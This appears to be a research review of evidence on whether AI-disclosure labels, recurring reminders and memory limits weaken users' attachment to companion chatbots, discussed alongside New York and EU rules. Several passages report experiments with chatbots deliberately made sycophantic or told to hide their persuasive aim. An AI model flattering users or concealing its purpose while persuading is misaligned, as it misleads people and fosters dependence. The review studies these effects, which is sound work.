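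Whether an effect of 0.15 is negligible also depends on how much harm there is to undo. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one in the same kind of eight-turn conversation, with 800 participants. Sycophancy raised people's belief that they were right by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair by 0.49 points. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, these effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations. A warning that lowered belief in being right by 0.20 standard deviations, the top of its range, would undo about a third of the harm. An improvement of 0.14 in willingness to repair would undo about half. The plain disclosure could therefore meet the team's standard for "no meaningful effect" and still be worth having, though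 this seems unlikely because the best estimate of its effect is only 0.03.

### Almost everyone already knew

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer the simplest explanation for why a plain disclosure does so little. In late July 2026, the week before the EU's disclosure rule took effect, they asked 1,500 British adults each for their views on one of 60 policies. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and gave their views again. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

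One group saw no label. Another first spent at least ten seconds on a page with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner then repeated this message above and below the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. After adjusting for people's initial views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference at 0.06 points (90% confidence interval about −2 to 2). They had decided in advance to treat the groups as practically equivalent if they differed by no more than 3.7 points, again a d of 0.15.

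They also found that any effect of the label on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, with a slightly positive estimate (1.35). This bound makes their experiment more informative about bonding than Ibrahim's.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But 98% of the unlabelled group also said, when asked, that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so there were few mistaken beliefs for a label to correct. Nearly a third of the unlabelled group remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

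The 98% figure may not hold for everyone. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes a researcher, Shen, who says that some users do not know chatbots are not real "because they're so convincing". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited adults from an online research panel for a short chat about policy, so their figure is weak evidence about children or people who are losing touch with reality. A user who believes a person is typing would learn something new from the label.

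### When people think they are talking to a human

Labelling a message as AI has had an effect in several experiments. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both who wrote a supportive message and who the recipient thought had written it. Messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. In a 2024 news release from USC, the researchers' university, Wakslak says that the two effects essentially cancelled each other out. The label had a smaller effect on people who felt more positively about AI, which suggests that its effect would be small among fans of companion apps.

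*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that in Yin's experiment, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. Accurate labelling removed the AI's advantage but didn't put it behind the human writers, which matters for someone with nobody else to write to. The paper also describes an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings during a 25-minute conversation and benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

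The penalty also appears in other settings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. They found it just as easy to understand. Advice labelled as written by a human and an AI together fared no better than advice labelled as written by an AI alone. Suspecting that an AI was involved can have a similar effect even without an AI label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people found supposedly human replies less empathic the more they believed an AI had edited them.

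*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured something nearer to attachment. German university students took turns with an unseen partner answering personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. The partner's answers came from either a real person or a language model playing a fictional student. The researchers had prepared all the answers beforehand, so they could present the same ones as human or as AI. Students then chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

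Among the 334 students in this comparison, closeness averaged 4.17 when they believed their partner was human and 3.72 when they believed it was AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote less (182 words versus 198), but used about the same share of personal and emotional language.

Students still grew closer to a partner labelled as AI. Their closeness rose by 1.03 points over the exchange, compared with 1.21 points under the human label. Subtracting these gains from the final scores suggests that more than half of the gap between the two groups existed before the personal questions began. The AI label seems to have lowered students' expectations of the partner more than it slowed the growth of closeness. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health difficulties, so their sample probably leaves out many of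 the users legislators most want to protect.

These results count against the strictest version of Nass and Moon's theory, that people respond to social cues automatically whatever they know. If that were true, the same answers would have produced the same closeness under either label. Knowing that the partner is an AI does matter, but the experiments compare people who know this with people who believe it is human. People who download Replika already know it is an AI, so any effect of that knowledge on the bond has been present since the first conversation. A notice that repeats what they know should not produce that effect again.

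A reminder would have to work as Assembly member Alex Bores supposed, by bringing back to mind that the chatbot is an AI. None of these experiments tests that idea. Ibrahim's participants exchanged eight messages with the chatbot and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's at most six, which left them little time to become so absorbed that they forgot what they were talking to, whereas New York's reminder comes after three hours. The banners in both experiments were also visible throughout, so they resemble the permanent disclosure that JCOTS recommends to Virginia more than an interruption.

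### Trusting a source less and following it anyway

Even when a label tells people something they didn't know, it may change what they think of a source without changing how much the source influences them. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people a hypothetical dispute and an AI-written reply about it, telling some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more, thought it was better and were more willing to ask the same source again, by 0.56 to 1.09 points. But they were not significantly more likely to think they were in the right, or significantly less willing to make amends.

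Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI authorship does not weaken the influence of sycophantic advice. They found no significant difference between the two groups but did not test whether the groups were equivalent, so their evidence is weaker than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other studies with similar results. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues found that a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories to a similar extent whether they thought it was a human or an AI.

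The difference between what users think of a companion app and how it affects them matters because the laws are aimed at the effects. A user might accept that a companion is only software, rate it as less trustworthy than a friend, and still turn to it first when upset.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

The label shown to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group did reduce the chatbot's influence. The card had the same badge and statement as the plain label, but it also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change participants' opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. The estimated effect of the disclosure was in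 the same direction for all 60 policies.

People in this group argued back more, both in their thoughts and in their messages. About 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the unlabelled group. They also found the conversation more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot than people who saw only the plain label. They did not become significantly angrier or leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 against 3.0).

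The drop in warmth is the most relevant result for attachment because it shows that a disclosure can change how people feel about a chatbot if they didn't already know they were talking to AI. The drop was modest and came after one short conversation with a political campaigner, and nobody knows whether it would last. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect might weaken as people get used to the notice.

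This disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence, but Ibrahim's sycophancy warnings did not clearly do so. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which their banners did not change. They cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who had recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that a general warning does not feel personally relevant, because people readily accept that others are biased but doubt that they are themselves. A warning might also give users the false impression that they understand how the system works, and so make them rely on it more.

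The wording probably matters as well. Ibrahim's banner said that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong, although the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side every time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly what the chatbot would argue and made them wait on the page for ten seconds. People also have more reason to resist a stranger who is pushing a flat tax than a confidant who says they behaved well. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate any one of these explanations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cannot tell which part of their disclosure produced its effect, since everyone in that group saw all of it.

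A companion app could offer a comparable disclosure by showing users the instructions behind the character, such as any instruction to ask personal questions or to express sadness when they leave. Many people who know that the character is software don't know about these instructions. No experiment has tested this kind of disclosure. It would also depend on the operator telling the truth, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

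### Can a disclaimer make people overconfident?

Some researchers worry that disclaimers fail or backfire. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produce in political discussions. This matches Ibrahim and colleagues' own results on personal conflicts.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that AI disclaimers can create overconfidence because some readers take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence for this is thin. The 52 participants did not talk to a chatbot. They rated short paragraphs of general information on finance, medicine or AI, which had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. The placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. Readers who saw no disclaimer still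 rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so it is doubtful that the question measured influence.

Todkar bases the claim about honesty on written comments, including one from a respondent who gained confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Some people probably do react this way, and the Reddit user whose feelings for Wren grew stronger through conversations about its code responded similarly. But a handful of comments cannot show that disclaimers raise trust on average. Respondents also trusted the paragraphs about AI no more than those about finance, and less than those about medicine.

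### No one has measured attachment over weeks

None of these label experiments followed companion users or measured attachment. The nearest outcomes were feeling understood, warmth, closeness to a stranger and the wish to return, all measured within one sitting. These may be early signs of a bond, but a person can briefly feel close to someone without becoming attached.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues measured people's attachment to chatbots and their distress at the thought of separation every week for a month. Distress rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, whichever version of the chatbot people talked to. An experiment that lasts eight messages could easily miss such a slow change. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour but did not test labels.

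No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to receive recurring reminders or none and then measured their attachment. Researchers still recommend reminders, and their untested proposals are reasonable to test. Li and colleagues doubt that a single disclosure can prevent attachment, and suggest combining continuing disclosure, particularly during emotionally charged exchanges, with limits on the interaction itself. UBC Engineering also reports that researchers think reminders within the chat could help, but attached users said that building relationships offline helped them most.

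A proper trial would need about 700 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited that many, but the Replika trial and the Study Bot experiment had far fewer. Weekly measurements would reduce the required number somewhat, but people also drop out over a month.

Such a trial would also need to recruit people who already use companion chatbots. Most of the newcomers Guingrich and Graziano introduced to Replika stopped using it once their trial ended, which suggests they had formed no attachment for reminders to weaken. Operators are best placed to run this new trial, because they could turn on reminders for a random half of their existing users wherever the law does not already require them.

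The trial should measure distress and time spent with other people as well as attachment, and it should be able to detect harm. MSUToday (2026) gives reasons to think reminders could make the people they are meant to protect more dependent and sadder.

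## Can reminders make lonely users worse off?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, think reminders can make lonely users worse off. In February 2026 they published an opinion paper in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences, titled, according to The Independent, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*.

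UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that people who bond with chatbots already know they are not talking to a human. Many confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. A reminder could lead them to confide more, which could strengthen the bond because confiding makes people feel closer to the listener. Reminding isolated users that their main source of support is not a person could also sadden them. The two researchers warn that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

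Their premise that users already know they are talking to an AI is well supported. Users say so themselves, and labelling a chatbot as AI had no detectable effect in experiments where nearly everyone already knew. But if a reminder tells users nothing new, it is hard to see how it could make them confide more or feel sadder, as the rest of the argument suggests. It would have to work by bringing the fact back to mind. Assembly member Alex Bores also supposes that reminders work this way, but he expects them to weaken users' attachment.

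### Do people confide more in a machine?

UW-Milwaukee quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that knowing a chatbot is a machine makes people more willing to open up to it. An experiment by Lucas and colleagues, cited in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, offers some support for this. People were more willing to share personal information with agents operated by a machine than with agents operated by a human. It may also matter that users owe a chatbot nothing, as well as that it doesn't judge them. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, valued a listener who would "never ask for anything in return".

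*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports a contrasting result from an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues. In it, 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam and found him more comforting, although most suspected both were chatbots. This suggests that a cue about identity can change how much people say without changing what they believe, and that making a chatbot seem less human reduces how much they confide in it.

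This evidence is a weak basis for policy, though. The researchers say the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude", and 22 people are too few to measure a small effect precisely. People's answers to D12 were also more emotional, though shorter. The questions covered health, work, social life and personal goals, and fear of judgement probably matters more when people are ashamed of what they have to say.

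In a much larger sample of students, Kleinert and colleagues also found that participants gave shorter answers when their conversation partner was labeled as AI. The difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the answers were no less personal.

*Digital Confessions* (2024) offers a plausible reason for these mixed results. In an experiment with 286 people, participants feared judgement less with a chatbot but trusted a human more, and they reported equally intimate disclosures to both. Only feeling anonymous directly affected how intimate the disclosures were. This suggests that the wording of a notice could matter a great deal. Campos-Castillo points out in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) that companion apps lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have. Reminding users of this would presumably make them confide less.

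On this evidence, stressing that a chatbot is not human seems unlikely to make people confide more on average. It might still do so for someone with a shameful secret. None of these experiments tested reminders on people who were already confiding in a companion chatbot.

### Does confiding deepen the bond?

Confiding in another person generally builds closeness. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites meta-analyses that link self-disclosure to liking and closeness. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a psychological model in which disclosure produces closeness when the listener's response makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. Chatbots are good at producing such responses.

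The evidence on chatbots themselves is more limited. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study by Ho and colleagues in which 98 people talked about themselves to an online partner and benefited as much from a chatbot as from a human. It also describes interviews by Skjuve and colleagues with 18 Replika users, whose conversations became more emotional as their trust and willingness to confide grew. Interviews like these cannot show whether confiding creates a bond or results from one.

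Kleinert and colleagues found that students who believed their partner was human felt closer when the partner disclosed more (a correlation of 0.24), but not significantly closer when they disclosed more themselves (0.12). If that carries over to companion apps, what a character makes up about itself could matter more for attachment than anything the user reveals. But the students exchanged answers for only about fifteen minutes, and confiding in a companion for months may still build a bond.

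### Confiding and well-being on Character.AI

Whether confiding in a chatbot leaves people better or worse off is a separate question. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Participants rated how comfortable they were sharing personal thoughts with chatbots and answered six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

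Among people who used the chatbots mainly for something other than companionship, those more willing to confide had slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08). Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the coefficient was 0.38 lower, at −0.30, so those more willing to confide tended to have lower well-being.

This result depends on how the researchers identified companionship users. Just under 12% of participants (about 130 people) gave companionship as their main purpose, while around half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". When the researchers used these descriptions instead, the difference shrank from 0.38 to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

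Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time cannot show this. Confiding might lower well-being, but people who feel low might also seek out a companion and have more to confide, or a bereavement might cause both the low well-being and the confiding. The last two explanations are plausible because the most revealing messages in the donated chats were mainly about emotional distress, suicidal thoughts and substance use, and people with such troubles would probably report low well-being wherever they talked about them. The correlation could hold even if confiding helped, since these users might have felt worse without it.

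In the survey, the link between companionship use and low well-being did not differ significantly between people with many confidants and people with few, although Stanford also singles out vulnerable users in its headline.

The study did not measure attachment separately, so it cannot support the claim that confiding deepens attachment. The closest question, whether users would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, is part of a scale measuring how intensively people use them. People who scored higher on that scale generally reported higher well-being.

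### Sadness that users already feel

The other way reminders could harm lonely users is by distressing them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not human. The idea comes from Li and Zhang's *Finding Love in Algorithms*, which examined the emotions that accompanied different kinds of exchange in posts on a Replika forum.

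If people are already sad about this, a notice could plausibly trigger that sadness at a bad moment. The posts don't show that it would, because Li and Zhang did not study notices. They also found more fear when a chatbot seemed to have a mind while users were confiding in it deeply, and a reminder might reassure someone in that situation.

Interviewed for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius cites her own research on Replika users, who found it especially distressing when the companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. Some described feeling suicidal afterwards. But a line of text from the app is very different from a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger, because the user doesn't lose the familiar personality.

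How much a notice hurts should also depend on what other support the user has. Laestadius worries about people who feel supported only by their chatbot. A member of the Reddit forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, however, wrote of a companion, "Solin isn't my life", and said they could technically live without him. For people who use the apps more to act out stories, a notice is probably just an interruption. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions on a Character.AI forum and describe users as both performers and directors.

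Label experiments found no drop in how understood people felt, which is some evidence against widespread distress. But they did not recruit isolated people who already had an AI companion, and an average across ordinary participants could easily hide harm to a small minority.

### The wish to join a companion

Campos-Castillo worries most that a reminder might make some users want to leave this reality and join the chatbot in its own. She notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. In Higley's interview, she also cites Washington Post reporting on two teenagers who regularly talked to chatbots before their deaths. Both had repeatedly written a phrase from an online community whose members try to "shift" to alternate realities.

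These cases are evidence that a vulnerable person can come to think of a chatbot as a place they could go. Neither account describes a reminder playing any part, so the cases are not evidence that a reminder caused or strengthened that idea. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that it is unclear whether interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use, or whether outside stress and mental health struggles led to both.

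The possibility still deserves weight because the harm would be irreversible. It is a good reason not to send a routine reminder that the chatbot is an AI to someone who has just mentioned suicide and needs a referral to crisis services.

### The case for reminding people anyway

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper and did not run a trial of reminders. Their claim that reminders deepen attachment depends on several steps all being true, and each step is uncertain. Their claim that reminders lack evidence of benefit is better supported than their claim that reminders may do harm.

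Some users may also be confused about what they are talking to. A child might not understand what a chatbot is, and an adult who is losing touch with reality might stop believing partway through a conversation that they are talking to one. Repeated notices make most sense for that adult, because an opening disclosure would come too early. If notices only briefly irritate everyone else, helping even a few confused people could justify them. But nobody has measured how much harm they might do to isolated users.

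Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie to a user about what it is and that marketing should never leave this ambiguous. But she objects to periodic reminders for people who already know they aren't talking to a human. She also says that people can know this and still feel that a chatbot is "a bit sentient".

A notice that the chatbot has no feelings could help some of these people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some people felt guilty about leaving their chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. Learning that it cannot be hurt might relieve their guilt. Zhang and colleagues recommend a notice saying that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. They have not tested it either, and it could be painful for someone who has no human care to turn to.

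### When to remind, and in what words

The two researchers propose studying which reminders are safe and when apps should send or pause them. They expect the topic of the conversation to matter most. A reminder during a conversation about loneliness could add to the user's distress, while one during a less emotional exchange might do little harm.

Hwang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, as do Li, Geng and colleagues. They want reminders especially around emotionally intense exchanges. Both sides have a point, because the moments when a bond is most likely to grow may also be when a reminder hurts most. New York's timer triggers reminders regardless of what the user is talking about.

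An app could consider how much a user is disclosing before it shows a reminder. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort messages by level of disclosure, and it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. At that accuracy, an app would still sometimes interrupt the wrong conversation, but reminders on a fixed timer don't take the conversation into account at all.

A trial could settle the disagreement by randomly assigning people who already use companion chatbots to one of four groups. One group would get no reminders, another would get them on a fixed timer, a third only during calm stretches of conversation, and a fourth just after confiding something painful. In each of the three reminder groups, half the users would read only that the chatbot is not human, and the other half would also see a suggestion to contact someone they trust. Researchers would measure loneliness before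 the trial, and mood and how much users confide right after each reminder. They would also measure attachment and time spent with other people every week for several months.

If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, lonely users should confide more after a reminder, feel sadder and become more attached over the following weeks, whereas attachment should fall if Bores is right. Reminders might also make people sadder but less attached. Legislators would then have to decide how much distress to accept for a given reduction in attachment.

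The trial would have to be large. About 700 people per group are enough to detect an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects on lonely users and on everyone else takes four times as many, or 2,800 per group, even if half the participants are lonely. Each effect is then estimated from half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again. Ma and colleagues put Character.AI's users at more than 20 million by 2025, so an operator could find enough people. But suicide is too rare for the trial to measure an effect on it. Researchers would need to ask participants about suicidal thoughts, offer immediate help and give an independent board the power to stop the trial.

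Laestadius told Kokal that outside researchers would struggle to get ethical approval to study people in emotional crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold the relevant data. She wants the companies to share it and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are. In New York, companies cannot withhold reminders, but the three-hour interval is a maximum, so they could randomise whether a reminder arrives at the three-hour mark or earlier, at a calmer point in the conversation.

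## Does a chatbot that forgets create weaker bonds?

A memory limit, unlike a reminder, doesn't require users to read or believe anything. Some legislators already treat chatbots that retain less as safer. JCOTS would consider exempting chatbots from some of its proposed duties if they keep no memory between conversations. From January 2027, New York will restrict what chatbots can recall about children.

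The argument that a forgetful chatbot creates weaker bonds draws on a theory of human relationships. In 1973 the psychologists Altman and Taylor proposed that relationships deepen as two people tell each other more, and more intimate, things. By this reasoning, a chatbot that recalls someone's exam or divorce makes them feel known, which leads them to confide more, and confiding strengthens the bond. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* likewise counts continuity over time among the things that make a relationship with an AI feel reciprocal.

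The effect of a memory limit may depend on how the chatbot forgets. ChatGPT's temporary chats keep no memory once a conversation ends, so the next one starts blank. Other chatbots drop the oldest text when their context window is full. *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, puts the window at about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the free version of Character.AI and 16,000 in free ChatGPT.

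With scheduled deletion, the operator removes information after a set time. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes a research system, MemoryBank, that comes close to this by adjusting how long it keeps each memory according to the memory's age and importance. New York's twelve-hour limit would have a similar effect on personal information. Many chatbots also let users turn memory off or delete stored memories.

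A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations never leads users to expect it to remember them, but one with a rolling window, which drops older material as new material comes in, forgets things that users have already seen it recall. Letting users control a chatbot's memory can protect only those who choose to limit it.

### Does being remembered make people open up?

Early evidence suggested that repeated contact was not enough to create a bond. Ueno (2026), in *Private Etymology*, describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks. They enjoyed the conversations less as time went on, and their feelings of friendship stayed low. Chatbots in 2021 were worse than today's in almost every way, so poor memory may not explain these results.

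CareCall is a Korean service that uses an AI to phone people and check on their health. According to Danisan, Jo and colleagues found in 2024 that users reported stronger bonds and more willingness to confide when CareCall showed that it remembered earlier calls.

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed this process session by session in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*. They asked 24 university students to talk in English to a voice agent called InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten days. InteLLA searched past conversations for relevant passages at every turn, and began each session after the first by referring to something the student had said earlier. After each session, students used seven-point scales to rate how familiar InteLLA felt, how comfortable they were telling it personal things, how well it remembered them, how good the conversation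 was and how much they enjoyed it.

The researchers then tested whether students' ratings of one quality predicted their ratings of another in the next session, after adjusting for stable differences between students and for each student's previous rating. Students who rated InteLLA's memory one point higher were 0.165 points more comfortable confiding in it in the next session. Each extra point of comfort went with 0.497 points more enjoyment in that same session. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of memory on enjoyment of 0.082 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.16). Apart from this indirect effect, memory had almost no link with later enjoyment (0.005).

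Students' relationship with InteLLA also seemed to shape how they judged its memory. They rated its memory higher if they had enjoyed the previous session more (0.34), found InteLLA more familiar (0.29) or felt more comfortable confiding in it (0.27). These coefficients are all larger than the one for memory predicting confiding. Every student used the same memory system, so those who already liked InteLLA may have given it more credit for remembering. This explanation is likely, because one of the two memory questions was whether InteLLA "understands me", and a student could agree with that without thinking about memory.

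The study also provides little evidence that confiding leads to a stronger bond, the last step of the argument. Familiarity, the rating closest to a bond, stayed flat over the ten days. None of the significant links that Sumida and colleagues report runs from memory or confiding to later familiarity.

The more basic problem is that all 24 students used an agent with memory. Their ratings show what tended to happen when the same agent seemed to remember more or less, but not what would have happened without memory. A student having a good week might have rated InteLLA's memory higher one day and talked more the next. Students might also have grown just as fond of an agent that remembered nothing from previous days, perhaps because it was friendly. Testing that would require a comparison group whose agent had no memory.

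Even if every link in the analysis were causal, the effects would be modest. If students' ratings of the chatbot's memory fell by three points, half the scale's range, their comfort in confiding would fall by about half a point and their enjoyment by a quarter of a point.

One student's interview suggests that forgetting can stop a bond from forming. InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and asked the same questions again. The student then treated it "more as speaking practice" and gave up on building a relationship. But InteLLA had opened almost every session by showing that it remembered earlier ones, so forgetting the cat's name was a disappointment. A chatbot that never remembers past sessions would not disappoint people in this way, and might not put them off.

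### What happens when researchers switch memory off

Two large trials randomly assigned people to chatbots with or without memory. In both, people clearly noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most of what the researchers measured.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot about their relationships, for example about setting boundaries. One group's chatbot had a memory, in the form of summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot had a profile of the person based on a questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them. People whose chatbot had a memory felt more strongly than the third group that it knew them and tailored its replies to them (by 0.67 standard deviations), but they felt no closer to it. Closeness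 averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without, and rose by about 0.15 points per session in both groups.

This is the most direct evidence against the argument for forgetful chatbots, because memory made people feel known without bringing them closer. But it doesn't rule out a slow effect. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points per session to the growth in closeness, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The true effect could therefore be slightly negative, or closeness could grow about 60% faster with memory than without it. If that faster growth lasted for months, it would matter a great deal to someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

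People rated their conversations as similarly intimate whether or not the chatbot had memory. But the number of personal disclosures in the transcripts grew by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. If the effect is real, memory led people to reveal more without noticing, which would raise privacy concerns even if attachment is unaffected.

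Removing memory did not protect people's willingness to turn to each other either. After five days, people were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, whether their chatbot recalled earlier conversations or recalled nothing. Among those whose chatbot used the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends or experts did not fall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on survey answers may seem machine-like, whereas recalling yesterday's conversation resembles talking to a person. This does not explain why comfort also fell among people whose chatbot recalled nothing. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots caused the fall.

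The chatbots with memory also had extra instructions on how to personalise their replies, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of memory. The instructions seem to have had an effect of their own, because after the first session, before there was anything to remember, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the no-memory group.

The other trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, lasted four weeks. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and varied whether it could access their earlier conversations. On average, people rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some signs of a relationship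 but "mostly had null effects". It had no significant effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It moved their view of the chatbot about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious to them.

A warm manner had almost five times the effect of memory on how far people saw the chatbot as a friend. Versions that expressed emotion and showed an interest in the user moved people's view of the chatbot 14.5 points towards "friend" compared with colder versions. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. An operator could therefore comply with a memory limit and still offer a chatbot that feels personalised.

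These trials are better evidence than Sumida's study, but they may underestimate the effect of memory in companion apps. The researchers recruited participants and gave them topics to discuss, and some of Kirk's participants spent the month on political questions. They had little reason to want the chatbot to remember them, unlike someone who has confided in a companion every day through a bad year. Neither trial tested a rolling window or scheduled deletion.

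### A stranger on a train

Forgetting could also lead users to confide more, which is the opposite of what it is meant to do. People sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they would not tell a friend, because they will never see that person again.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested this with 127 people who each had two short chats about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to one group as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they told it. It introduced itself to the other group as a companion that would remember and get to know them, and their second chat showed the first one above it. Both versions asked the same scripted questions, about loneliness in one chat and hobbies in the other.

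When people discussed loneliness first, they felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger than to the companion (about 5.9 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). When they discussed hobbies first, they were about equally comfortable with both, but more eager to keep talking to the companion (5.5 versus 4.4). Some users of the companion said the easy questions had helped them open up later.

The chats usually lasted three or four minutes, so the experiment measured first impressions. It suggests that a promise to forget may help people raise a painful subject with a chatbot they have just met, while a promise to remember makes them want to come back. If so, people might confide more in a chatbot without memory, but fewer might use it regularly. The effect on return visits is probably more important for attachment, since a bond needs repeated contact.

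### Users who supply the past themselves

People who want a shared past with a chatbot can also supply it themselves. Danisan interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, 11 of whom described the chatbot forgetting something they had told it. Some corrected it or repeated the facts. One copied old conversations and condensed them into bullet points. Another pinned messages to keep them available to Character.AI, and said they repeated their own version of events until the chatbot accepted it.

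Reminding a chatbot of what it has forgotten takes effort and can be upsetting. One user compared the chatbot's forgetting to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another, who had spent at least 30 hours with one Character.AI character and relied on it as "a huge crutch", said talking to these companions was like talking to "a human with dementia". But a bond can survive forgetting. People do not usually stop loving a relative who has dementia, and this user kept reminding the characters of what they had forgotten.

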